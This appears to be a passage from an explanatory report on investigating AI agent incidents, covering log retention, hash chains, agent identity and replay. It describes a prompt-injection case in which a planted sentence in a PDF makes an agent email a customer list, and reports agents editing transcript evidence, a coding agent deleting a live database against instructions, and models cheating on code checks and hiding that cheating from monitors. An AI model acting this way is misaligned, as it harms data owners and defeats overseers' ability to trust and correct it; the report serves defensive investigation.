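Data-protection law gives organisations a reason to log less detail and delete logs sooner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. An agent's transcript can easily contain much more personal data than a security log needs. In the invoice example, a complete log would include the customer list, so an attacker could also steal the list from the company's security log.

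The GDPR does not set a standard retention period for security logs or list the fields an investigation needs. A company can argue that it needs a year of tool calls to detect slow attacks, but it has to justify that period and consider whether it needs the full text as well. The GDPR also requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and Wityak expects a regulator to examine those measures after an incident. A company that deleted everything after a week would have less personal data to lose in a breach, but it might struggle to explain what happened to any data that was taken.

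*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges this conflict and recommends the strongest protection against tampering only for the records that matter most. Records of payments and permission changes are easy to identify as important, but the most important record may look routine at the time. In the invoice example, the event that explains the leak is the opening of an ordinary supplier's PDF.

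A lawsuit can force a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve such output logs, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

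Such an order stops deletion from the day it takes effect, but it cannot recover records that have already expired or that a vendor never kept. Mondaq's *Ephemerality And Managing Records In The Age Of AI* warns that companies face the same problem internally, because many AI tools keep little by design and the output behind a business decision may no longer exist when a dispute begins. The company may then have a duty to preserve a record that only its vendor could have kept.

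Even when a record is preserved, the people who need it may not be able to get it. According to *HANSARD*, owners of proprietary systems routinely withhold evidence from the people it is used against. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep information about incidents and give it to investigators on request. Until the law requires this, a company affected by someone else's agent may know that a transcript exists but be unable to read it.

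### Logs that an agent can change

A log is weak evidence if the agent's account can write to it. Claude Code's local transcripts, like OpenClaw's, are ordinary files in the user's home directory, and an agent running under the clerk's account can often change any file the clerk can. An attacker who plants an instruction to email a customer list could also plant one to delete the lines recording the email.

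Software restrictions on the agent may not prevent this. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents similar to OpenClaw and found that all four enforced file access limits at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text. An attacker who takes control of that process through malicious input may therefore be able to bypass the limits.

The general problem, according to *HANSARD*, is that "the record is produced by the suspects". *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research documented attempts by agents to edit or delete transcript evidence.

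Sending each event off the machine to a central store as soon as it happens partly solves the problem. The store should be append-only, meaning that the sender can add records but not change or delete existing ones. If the clerk's laptop sends the `tool_result` event for the customer file at 10:00 and an attacker takes over the harness at 10:01, the attacker can edit the laptop's copy but not the central one. The attacker can still suppress later events or send false ones. An administrator of the central store may also be able to delete records, so the people who run the agents should not have that access.

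OpenAI describes its compliance logs as immutable files. Immutability prevents a customer's agent from rewriting OpenAI's copy, but a copy the customer downloads is only as safe as the place where the customer stores it. If OpenAI is under investigation, outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's account of its own agents.

Tallam connects such measures to a much older principle from the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which holds that a system should at least reliably record any compromise it can't prevent. A hash chain is one way to make changes to a record detectable.

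### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and a secure function makes it infeasible to find different data with the same one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the current log entry and the previous hash:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))*

Here *e(i)* is the entry, *h(i−1)* is the previous hash, *H* is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the values end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, *h(0)*.

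As a toy example, suppose each log entry has a three-digit code, the starting value is 000, and *H* is the remainder after dividing the joined number by 997.

| *i* | Log entry | Code *e(i)* | Joined number | Hash *h(i)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read the invoice | 412 | 000412 | 412 |
| 2 | Agent opened the customer file | 230 | 412230 | 469 |
| 3 | Agent sent the email | 875 | 469875 | 288 |

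An intruder now changes the second entry to "Agent opened the price list", which has the code 618. An auditor who repeats the calculation joins 412 and 618 and gets a hash of 857, but the log contains 469. The mismatch shows that someone has changed the second entry or its hash.

The intruder could replace the stored 469 with 857. The auditor would then find a mismatch at the third entry, because the hash of 857875 is 455 but the log contains 288. To hide one change, the intruder has to recalculate every later hash.

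A real log needs a much stronger hash function, because many different records would share a hash if there were only 997 possible values. Sharif's proposed format uses SHA-256, which produces 256-bit values. It also uses RFC 8785, a standard that defines a single way to write any piece of JSON. Without that standard, two programs could write the same fields in different orders and get different hashes.

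The hash chain also has to cover the original records, not the processed copies in a SIEM. If Splunk cuts off a long entry at 10,000 bytes, or processing software masks a customer's name, the hash will no longer match even though nobody has tampered with the log.

### Why the chain needs an outside anchor

An intruder who controls the whole log can replace all the affected hashes. In the example, the altered chain would contain 412, 857 and 455, and every calculation would be correct. Only someone who already knew that the third hash had been 288 could detect the change.

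The solution, called anchoring, is to regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder cannot change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes using a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, for selected events. The blockchain would hold values derived from the records rather than the sensitive text. A separate organisation that stores the hashes with their times could serve the same purpose, if investigators trust it not to cooperate with the intruder.

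The interval between anchors determines how much of the log an intruder can rewrite. If the software anchors the chain every hour, an agent that acts at 10:05 may have until 11:00 to alter the record of that action and recalculate the chain. It could also remove the last few entries, since the shorter chain would still be valid. Anchoring after every payment or permission change would reduce that risk for the most important events.

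A digitally signed log still needs an anchor if the harness holds the signing key, because anyone who takes over the harness can alter the entries and sign them again. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents' records can be checked, therefore treats who wrote a record as decisive. Of the 16 agent frameworks it examined, 13 kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log that the running software itself wrote.

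*Hearsay* also tested how well its method detects changes. It fixed the rules before creating the records, then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On another set in five formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations. These results suggest that the main obstacle is the lack of checkable records, though intruders' changes may be harder to detect than those in a benchmark.

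Hash chains can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data, because removing an old entry prevents later hashes from being checked. A platform can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text, such as a customer list, and keep proof that it once existed. However, someone could still recover a short value, such as an email address, by hashing guesses and comparing them with the stored hash. The platform should therefore add a secret random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value when it deletes the text.

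### Events that were never logged

A hash chain cannot reveal that the software failed to record an event. If a compromised harness never logs the opening of the customer file, the chain contains only the invoice and the email. The first hash is still 412, and joining it to the email's code gives 412875, which produces a hash of 117. If the platform anchors 117, every later check will succeed.

Numbering the entries reveals only some omissions. If the harness numbers an event that then fails to reach the SIEM, the gap is visible. If the harness never creates the event, the next one takes its number, leaving no gap. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) distinguishes proving that a record is intact from proving that it is true. A correctly signed and anchored entry can be false, and an anchored log can omit an event that someone suppressed.

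*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the argument for a log that may omit actions but never records actions that didn't happen. A forbidden action in such a log disproves a company's claim that its agent followed the rules. If the log shows no forbidden action, either the agent obeyed the rules or it broke them and the log omitted the violation. Both cases produce the same records, so no method that reads only those records can tell them apart.

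The same limitation applies to approvals. If an agent writes "the clerk approved this email" in its log, an auditor needs a separate record from the approval system to confirm it. A second agent's review of the log does not supply that record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that when two agents built on the same model confirm each other, they amount to one opinion, and that in the worst case an internal audit based on that model and the provider's logs may find nothing.

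Independent records, such as the mail service's and the laptop's logs in the invoice example, can reveal an omission because the agent would have to suppress every copy to hide it. A draft architecture at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) would make such records more systematic. Each participant in a task would keep its own audit record and pass on information that links the records. An independent third party could also log them.

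Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an October 2026 economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden. In the model, random audits reliably deter violations only if the evidence survives an agent's attempts to conceal the violations.

The model provider's copy can serve as one such independent record. In the *Hearsay* tests, the provider's copy of every model call matched the agent's ledger exactly. If a call appeared in the provider's copy but not in the ledger, an investigator would have good reason to suspect that someone had removed it from the ledger. Under ZDR the provider normally has no copy, and for many other customers the comparison is possible for 30 days at most.

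## Linking records to an agent, a person and a task

Comparing the mail service's log with the agent's own events helps only if an investigator can tell which entries describe the same action. The entries need to share a value that identifies the agent, the person it was working for, or the task. In ordinary office software, the person who signs in usually also chooses each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that with agents, the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request can all be different.

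### Whose name appears in the file store's log

A file store identifies whoever opens a file by the credential sent with the request. This is often an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts in place of a password. If the customer file from the invoice example is in the company's online file store, the log entry depends on which credential the agent uses.

| Credential | Entry in the file store's log | Question it leaves open |
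|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own token | `clerk@example.com` opened `customers.xlsx` | Did the clerk or an agent open the file? |
| A shared service account | `finance-agents` opened `customers.xlsx` | Which agent opened it, and for whom? |
| The agent's own identity, with authority from the clerk | `invoice-agent-07`, acting for `clerk@example.com`, opened `customers.xlsx` | Did the clerk's request call for it? |

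When the agent uses the clerk's own token, its activity looks like the clerk's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It warns that running an agent under a user's account undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. Both an innocent clerk and one who stole the list could say that the agent opened the file.

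Someone else could also have used the token, because a bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) reduces this risk by making the sender prove that it also holds a secret key.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. If several agents share one, the file store's log doesn't show which agent acted. Giving each agent its own account solves only part of the problem, because one agent may act for many users at once, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) notes. The investigator then has to identify the user from the harness's events, if they were kept.

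NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. This also lets a company give an agent fewer permissions than the employee operating it. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an October 2026 event that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

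Even so, an accurate entry can mislead. In the invoice example, the agent had the clerk's authority to use the file store, but it opened the customer file because of a sentence an attacker wrote. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a case of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who should not have it. The log would correctly name the agent and the clerk but omit the attacker.

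Even if the clerk had approved the call, the approval would not show that the clerk understood it. NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" without reading when agents ask for permission too often. A Cowork `tool_decision` event that attributes the approval to the user shows only that someone accepted the call.

### Identifiers for sessions, prompts and operations

A correlation identifier is a value copied into several records to show that they belong to the same task. Cowork's events contain identifiers for different amounts of work, and a counter for ordering the events.

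| Field | What it identifies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| `session.id` | One Cowork session, even if it stops and resumes | A session can include several unrelated requests |
| `prompt.id` | All the events that followed from one user prompt | It does not give their order |
| `event.sequence` | An event's position in a count | The count can restart during a session |
| `trace_id` | One OTel trace, which may include several programs | Cowork provides it only on some deployments |
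| `span_id` | One operation within a trace | The same |

Elastic's *Claude Cowork*, the documentation for a competing log-search product, includes a sample record of a user's prompt. The record has a session identifier, a prompt identifier, the sequence number 0 and a time accurate to the millisecond.

Cowork adds `trace_id` and `span_id` to its events only on what Anthropic calls third-party deployments, which do not use Anthropic accounts, and only if an administrator turns on a beta feature. Those deployments also lack the `user.email` field and identify the user in `enduser.id` instead. A company with both types of deployment could therefore record the same employee under two different identifiers. Both types provide the operating-system login name in `process.owner`.

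Claude Code can also continue a trace that another program started. If a company's application launches an agent through Anthropic's software development kit, the kit passes the application's trace details to the new process. According to Anthropic, the agent's event records then have the application's `trace_id`, so one search can find both the customer's request to the application and the tool calls that followed. This feature is also in beta, and its span names may change.

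### Ordering events after a session restarts

A Cowork session can stop when a task sits idle or when someone restarts the desktop app. When the session resumes, it keeps its `session.id`, but `event.sequence` starts over, so two events hours apart can have the same number.

In the invented session below, the clerk starts the morning by asking the agent to email customer details to a business partner. The app restarts at lunchtime, and in the afternoon the agent opens an invoice that contains a planted instruction. The table leaves out the model requests and permission decisions between these events. Its last column gives each event's position if an analyst sorts by the counter, then by time.

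| Time | `event.sequence` | Event | Position when sorted by the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | 0 | Clerk's morning request | 1 |
| 10:00:11 | 3 | Agent opens the customer file | 3 |
| 10:00:19 | 6 | Agent sends the email | 5 |
| 14:30:05 | 0 | Clerk's afternoon request | 2 |
| 14:30:12 | 3 | Agent opens the invoice | 4 |
| 14:30:20 | 6 | Agent writes a summary | 6 |

The agent opened the invoice more than four hours after it sent the email, but sorting the records by the counter puts the invoice first. An analyst might therefore wrongly conclude that the planted instruction caused a leak.

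Anthropic advises customers to sort by `event.timestamp` and to use the `event.sequence` counter only for events with the same timestamp. In Splunk, the search would end with `sort 0 event.timestamp event.sequence`. Sorting by the counter alone, as in the earlier example for a single session, is reliable only if the session never restarted. Some documentation can lead readers into this mistake, because Anthropic's own page from June 2026 described the counter as always increasing within a session, and Panther's schema describes it the same way.

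Timestamps can also make the order of events unclear. Cowork normally sends events from the user's computer, and if their timestamps come from that computer's clock, correcting the clock during a session could put later events before earlier ones. The counter still gives the right order between restarts. If two tools run at the same time, the slower one's `tool_result` event may appear second even though that tool started first. Subtracting the recorded duration from the event's timestamp gives an approximate starting time.

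### Joining the invoice records

If the customer file is on the clerk's laptop, as in the original example, and the company has switched on tool details, the records might look like this, with shortened identifiers.

| Source | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork | 10:00:02 | Prompt from `clerk@example.com`; session S41; prompt P7 |
| Cowork | 10:00:09 | Read `invoice-0883.pdf`; session S41; prompt P7 |
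| Cowork | 10:00:15 | Read `customers.xlsx`; session S41; prompt P7 |
| Cowork | 10:00:21 | Sent email to `x@example.net`; session S41; prompt P7 |
| Mail service | 10:00:20 | Message from `clerk@example.com` to `x@example.net` |
| Laptop security software | 10:00:15 | Cowork, under the login `aclerk`, opened `customers.xlsx` |

An investigator who starts with the suspicious email could join them as follows:

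1. Search Cowork's events for a call to the mail tool with the same recipient, from the same user, at about the same time. The mail service's entry is a second earlier because Cowork writes its event after the tool finishes.
2. Take the prompt identifier, P7, from that event and search for every other event that has it. This finds the clerk's request and the two files.
3. Sort these events by time. The agent read both files before it sent the email, so either could have influenced the message.
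4. Compare the file path and login name with the laptop's log. This confirms that Cowork opened the customer file, using a record that the harness did not write.
5. Search for session S41 to find any earlier prompts, because text from those parts of the session may still have been in the agent's context.

The search by prompt identifier is exact, but no identifier connects the email to the tool call, so the investigator has to match those two records by recipient, user and time. With Cowork's default settings, the recipient is missing too, leaving only the user and the time. If the clerk also sent an ordinary email by hand at 10:00:18, the investigator could not be sure which message came from the agent.

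Now suppose software between Cowork and Splunk removes `prompt.id`. The investigator can still find the tool call that sent the email, but has to infer from its timestamp which request led to it. That inference is fairly safe if the clerk made only one request in the session. If the clerk also typed "email the supplier that we've received the invoice" while the first task was still running, the leak might look like an attempt to carry out that request, and the investigator could blame the clerk's instruction instead of the planted sentence.

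### How concurrent agents multiply the candidates

Matching records by time is less reliable when more agents share an account. Suppose an investigator wants to know which agent opened a customer file, and the file store shows that the account `finance-agents` opened it at 10:00:15. The harness records when each agent read a file, but not which file. The two systems' clocks may differ by up to five seconds, so the investigator has to consider every read between 10:00:10 and 10:00:20.

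The average number of false candidates is:

*false candidates = k × r × w*

Here *k* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of files each one reads per minute, and *w* is the width of the window in minutes. If each agent reads six files per minute, a ten-second window contains one false candidate per agent on average. The last column below gives the chance that a random choice among the candidates is correct, assuming the agents read files independently and at random times.

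| Agents sharing the account | Average number of false candidates | Chance that a random choice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 20 | 5% |

When there is only one agent, the investigator knows which agent acted, even if the tool call is uncertain. An investigator who chose at random among twenty agents would probably blame the wrong one, and perhaps the wrong employee.

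Aligning the clocks more closely would help. If the investigator could narrow the window to one second by comparing events that clearly appear in both logs, twenty agents would produce two false candidates on average, and a random choice would be correct about 43% of the time. But agents that start on the same schedule tend to read files at the same moments, so the actual odds would be worse. If the file store recorded the harness's identifier for each tool call, the investigator would find one match however many agents were running.

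### Sub-agents and other companies

An agent can delegate part of its work to a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues note that a sub-agent may have its own memory, credentials and hidden instructions. Within Claude Code, nested traces link the sub-agent to the agent that delegated the work, but a service may receive only the sub-agent's credential with its request.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, supports requests in which an agent acts on behalf of a user. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, this does not fully cover requests that pass through longer chains of services, so the last service's log may still not mention the user.

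The connection is even easier to lose when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the clerk's agent asks a supplier's agent to change a delivery address. The supplier's agent runs on another vendor's platform and sends the change to a freight company. The address turns out to be false, and the freight company investigates.

| Organisation | Evidence it may hold | How its records identify the request |
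|---|---|---|
| Clerk's company | Sign-ins, Cowork events, network logs | Clerk's account, `session.id`, `prompt.id` |
| Anthropic | Transcript of the clerk's agent | Anthropic's session identifier |
| Supplier | Message from the clerk's agent, its own agent's events | The supplier's own task number |
| Vendor of the supplier's agent | Transcript of the supplier's agent | The vendor's own session identifier |
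| Freight company | The request to change the address | The supplier's API key and a network address |

The freight company can trace the request only as far as the supplier. The supplier must then find the message that prompted its agent to act, and ask the clerk's company to find the matching Cowork session. At each step, the link may depend on the time and text of the message. If any company in the chain has deleted its records, the freight company may never trace the request to the clerk. Investigators had to match evidence across two companies after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

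The companies could send a `trace_id` with each request, but every recipient would have to accept it, record it and pass it on. The ID would not prove that a request was authorized, because a hijacked agent could send a false one or copy one from another task. It would help investigators find related records, but they would still have to check each record.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two separate maps of an agent's work, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and where it went. In the original invoice example, authority passes from the clerk to the agent to the mail service, while information passes from the attacker's PDF to the agent's context to the outgoing email. The attacker appears only on the information map, so even a perfect record of delegation would not show where the instruction came from.

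*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) describes how the evidence is split when someone else's agent attacks a company. The agent's vendor has a step-by-step record of what the agent did but does not see the company's identity, cloud and application logs. The company has those logs but never sees the attacker's prompts. Parnes also criticises an October 2026 NIST document on AI incidents for leaving out identity records. He co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the division of evidence he describes follows from how agents work.

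Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 also asked for better ways to trace work across agents and to share information about incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they discussed common formats for incident records and closer management of the accounts that agents use. A common format would make two companies' records easier to combine, but it would not create a link that neither company had recorded.

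### Which identity tools exist and which are proposals

Companies can already give agents separate identities, and some logs within a single vendor's products record both the agent and the user, as Microsoft's `CopilotInteraction` entries do. Preserving that information through a chain of agents and services is harder. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably let someone trace an agent's actions to a person from end to end, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and challenge them afterwards.

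Forkast's *What is agent identity* reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. NIST's August post separates standards that companies can use now from newer work that builds on them. The table adds the Coalition for Secure AI's proposal and NIST's planned guide.

| Method | What it would add to the evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access that a user has delegated to a program | Available |
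| SPIFFE, a system for identifying running programs | Cryptographic proof of which program made a request | Available |
| DPoP | Proof that the sender holds a key as well as a token | Available |
| Transaction Tokens | Details of the original authority, passed along a chain of people and agents | In development |
| WIMSE, a project on program identity | Identity for programs that work across several systems | In development |
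| Agent credentials from the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for sign-in | A link between a consumer and the consumer's agent | Early work |
| Coalition for Secure AI's short-lived identities | A link between each action and the agent's current code and model | Proposed |
| NIST practice guide | Tested examples of how to combine such methods | Not yet published |

Under the Coalition for Secure AI's proposal, each agent would have a temporary identity that includes claims such as a signature of its current code and model, and the system would check these claims at every critical operation. If someone had replaced the agent's model the day before an incident, the records could show the change, which an ordinary account name would not, but they would not show what the agent had read.

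NIST began its own project in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions about how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, make logs of their actions tamper-proof, and connect each action to a person's authorisation. At a conference reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that the agency received about 650 responses and that standards are normally much more mature when it starts this kind of work.

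In September, NIST finalised separate guidance on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). In October, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The principles call for every agent to have a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

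The project is still at an early stage. In November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now use in place of "AI" under a September 2026 executive order.) NIST plans to demonstrate the principles in business and consumer settings before publishing the practice guide.

The February paper limits the project's first phase to agents that a company can control and observe, and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. This makes the project more manageable, because a company can require its own agents to use a particular identity system. It cannot require this of an attacker's agent, which may use a stolen token and appear in the log under an employee's name.

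## Working out why the agent acted

Suppose the investigator has joined the invoice records and knows that the agent read `invoice-0883.pdf`, opened `customers.xlsx`, emailed the customer list to `x@example.net` and told the clerk that the invoices matched. At least five explanations fit those actions.

| Explanation | How it could have happened here |
|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A hidden sentence in the PDF told the agent to send the list |
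| Badly worded request | The clerk wrote "check the invoices and send the list to our contact", meaning a list of mismatches |
| Model error | The request was clear and the PDF harmless, but the model confused two files |
| Stolen account | Someone using the clerk's sign-in asked for the customer list |
| The model's own pursuit of a goal | Nobody asked for the email, but the model chose it as a step towards some result, such as getting an outside service to check the suppliers' names |

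Several of these can happen without an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses the term "harmful misoperation" for cases in which an agent acts on a vague request, or in a situation it can only partly observe, and does something the user did not intend. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of damage without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

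Each pair of explanations predicts a difference in some record beyond the list of actions.

| Explanations to separate | Extra record | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction or badly worded request | The clerk's prompt | If the prompt never mentions sending anything, bad wording is unlikely |
| Planted instruction or model error | The invoice text as the model received it | An order to email the list to that address points to an attacker |
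| Planted instruction or stolen account | The prompt and the invoice text | A thief's order would be in the prompt, a planted one in the PDF |
| Planted instruction or own goal | The rest of the context, including memory and tool descriptions | If no text asks for the email, a planted instruction is unlikely |
| Badly worded request or model error | Earlier messages in the session | They may show what "the list" meant |
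| Badly worded request or stolen account | Sign-in and device logs | An unfamiliar device points to a thief |
| Badly worded request or own goal | The prompt and any later corrections | Wording that could cover the email points to the request |
| Model error or stolen account | The prompt | A harmless request points to an error |
| Model error or own goal | Written reasoning and repeated replays | A stated purpose for the email points to a goal, mixed-up file names to an error |
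| Stolen account or own goal | The prompt | An explicit order to send the list points to a thief |

Most of these comparisons need only prompts, documents and sign-in logs. It is much harder to tell whether the model made an error or pursued a goal of its own, because that depends on the model's written reasoning and on replays, which are both weak evidence.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same incident. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (such as training and the design of the harness), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). A planted instruction might succeed because the harness did not check incoming text and the model then treated that text as an order. Finding the planted sentence in the PDF would show what the attacker did, but not the weakness that let it work.

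Even a developer with full access may be unable to determine why a model behaved as it did. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

### Preserving what the model received

To test these explanations, an investigator needs the context as it stood before each important action. Some parts of it can change within hours.

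| Part of the context | Why it matters | How an investigator can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions can cause an action by themselves | The developer replaces it without keeping dated versions |
| Retrieved documents | Any of them may contain a planted instruction | Someone edits or deletes the original |
| Memory | A note from an earlier session can influence a later one | The agent overwrites the note |
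| Tool descriptions | The text that explains a tool to the model can itself contain instructions | The tool's supplier updates it |
| Model version and settings | Another model or setting may produce a different action from the same text | The provider retires the model or changes what its name refers to |

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt that told Grok how to respond on a political topic. Someone reading only the conversations would have seen the strange answers but not the changed system prompt.

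Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both reads from and writes to the agent's memory. The writes show when a false note was stored, and the reads show whether the agent retrieved it during the incident. They also recommend recording the versions of tools and skills (packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do), since a tool's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

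The contents of documents are easy to overlook because the log keeps their names. An attacker who can edit a shared file can delete the planted sentence an hour after the leak. The tool call still contains the right file name, but an investigator who opens the file finds nothing wrong. A stored hash would show that the file had changed, but only a saved copy or an old version could restore the sentence. The investigator also needs the text that software extracted from a PDF, because a person looking at the page may not notice white letters on a white background.

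In context compaction, the harness replaces a long context with a shorter version. A full transcript may therefore include text that was no longer in the context when the model acted. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) distinguishes the complete history of a task, which a full transcript preserves, from the context the agent receives at a given step.

Suppose the agent reads the invoice at step 10 and the harness compacts the context at step 40. The new summary includes "still to do: send the customer list to x@example.net", and the agent sends the email at step 41. By then, nothing in the model's context shows that the instruction came from a supplier's PDF. To trace the instruction, an investigator needs both the summary and the text that the harness summarised.

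The missing source may also change what the model does. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that presented a wrong claim, in identical wording, either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or memory. Relabelling the claim raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

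*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) points out that errors in a summary can persist, because each compacted context becomes part of the input to the next compaction. It also found that agents took extra steps after compaction, often apparently to recover lost information. An agent that opens the customer file a second time may therefore be recovering data that the harness removed from its context. Without a record of the compaction, an investigator might mistake the second read for a special interest in the file.

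### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do, can reveal a lot about why it acted. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. In the invoice example, a line such as "the invoice says to send the customer list, so I will do that first" would connect the email to the planted sentence.

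In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) asked three models to find the faulty step in 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The models succeeded 56% to 59% of the time when they could see the agent's reasoning, and their success rate fell by 42 to 46 percentage points when they couldn't. The reasoning would probably help less in a real incident, because the errors in these runs were artificial and the agent's reasoning often revealed them.

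Investigators may not have the agent's reasoning. A vendor may withhold it, partly to protect trade secrets, or supply a summary that omits the important line. Anthropic's transcripts of local sessions leave it out. In the collection that Xu and Gao used, only two of the eight text-based agent systems recorded their reasoning.

Even when a model's reasoning is available, it may not reflect what drove the action. A model can write a plausible justification for an email it would have sent anyway, or leave out the text that influenced its decision. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide the cheating. Late-2026 work by the UK AI Security Institute and by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggests that models are getting better at reasoning without writing the steps down.

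Some direct evidence also suggests that a model's internal state can contain information missing from its answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked small models to find the faulty step in failed runs. One model, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of the shorter runs, whichever way they asked. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found it in 48%. The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on labelled examples. The model was also judging other agents' runs rather than explaining its own actions. An investigator would also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

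Written reasoning is therefore most useful when another record supports it. If the reasoning quotes the planted sentence and the saved invoice contains the same words, together they are strong evidence. The sentence may still have caused the leak even if the reasoning doesn't mention the invoice. An attacker might also use the planted text to make the agent write a false reason, such as "the clerk approved this transfer". Li and colleagues list distorted logs among the risks of letting an agent process an attacker's content.

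### Why a replay may differ

An investigator with the full context can give it to the same model again, but the model may respond differently. Models produce text one token at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

Setting the software to always pick the most likely token removes that source of variation, but not all others. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can affect the total because computers round each result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the software picks.

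Small differences then accumulate, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token had a 99.9% chance of matching the original, a 1,000-token response would have a 37% chance of matching throughout. The agent might still take the same action, since different wording can lead to the same tool call.

The agent's surroundings can also change the outcome, as Gruber and Hilgert found when outside services gave OpenClaw varying responses. Pakhomov and Nijkamp isolated this kind of problem by replacing the model with a fixed script. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated agent task, then restored each one and continued it with the script. Some tools in the simulation fail at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, they diverged in 20.

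The saved states matched exactly, but they did not include the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls would fail. Five restored copies of each state agreed with one another because they all started the generator from the same wrong position. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was faithful. Saving and restoring the generator's position removed every divergence from the original run.

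Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, because the customer does not control the provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest comparing many runs instead, with and without a change to the agent's history. In the invoice example, an investigator could test several versions in a copy of the system with a fake mail service.

| Version of the history | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | How often the agent sends the list |
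| Planted sentence removed | Whether the leak depends on that sentence |
| Harmless sentence of the same length in its place | Whether any added text has the same effect |
| Same sentence, presented as the clerk's message | Whether the apparent source matters |
| Same sentence added to a clean invoice | Whether it can cause a leak elsewhere |

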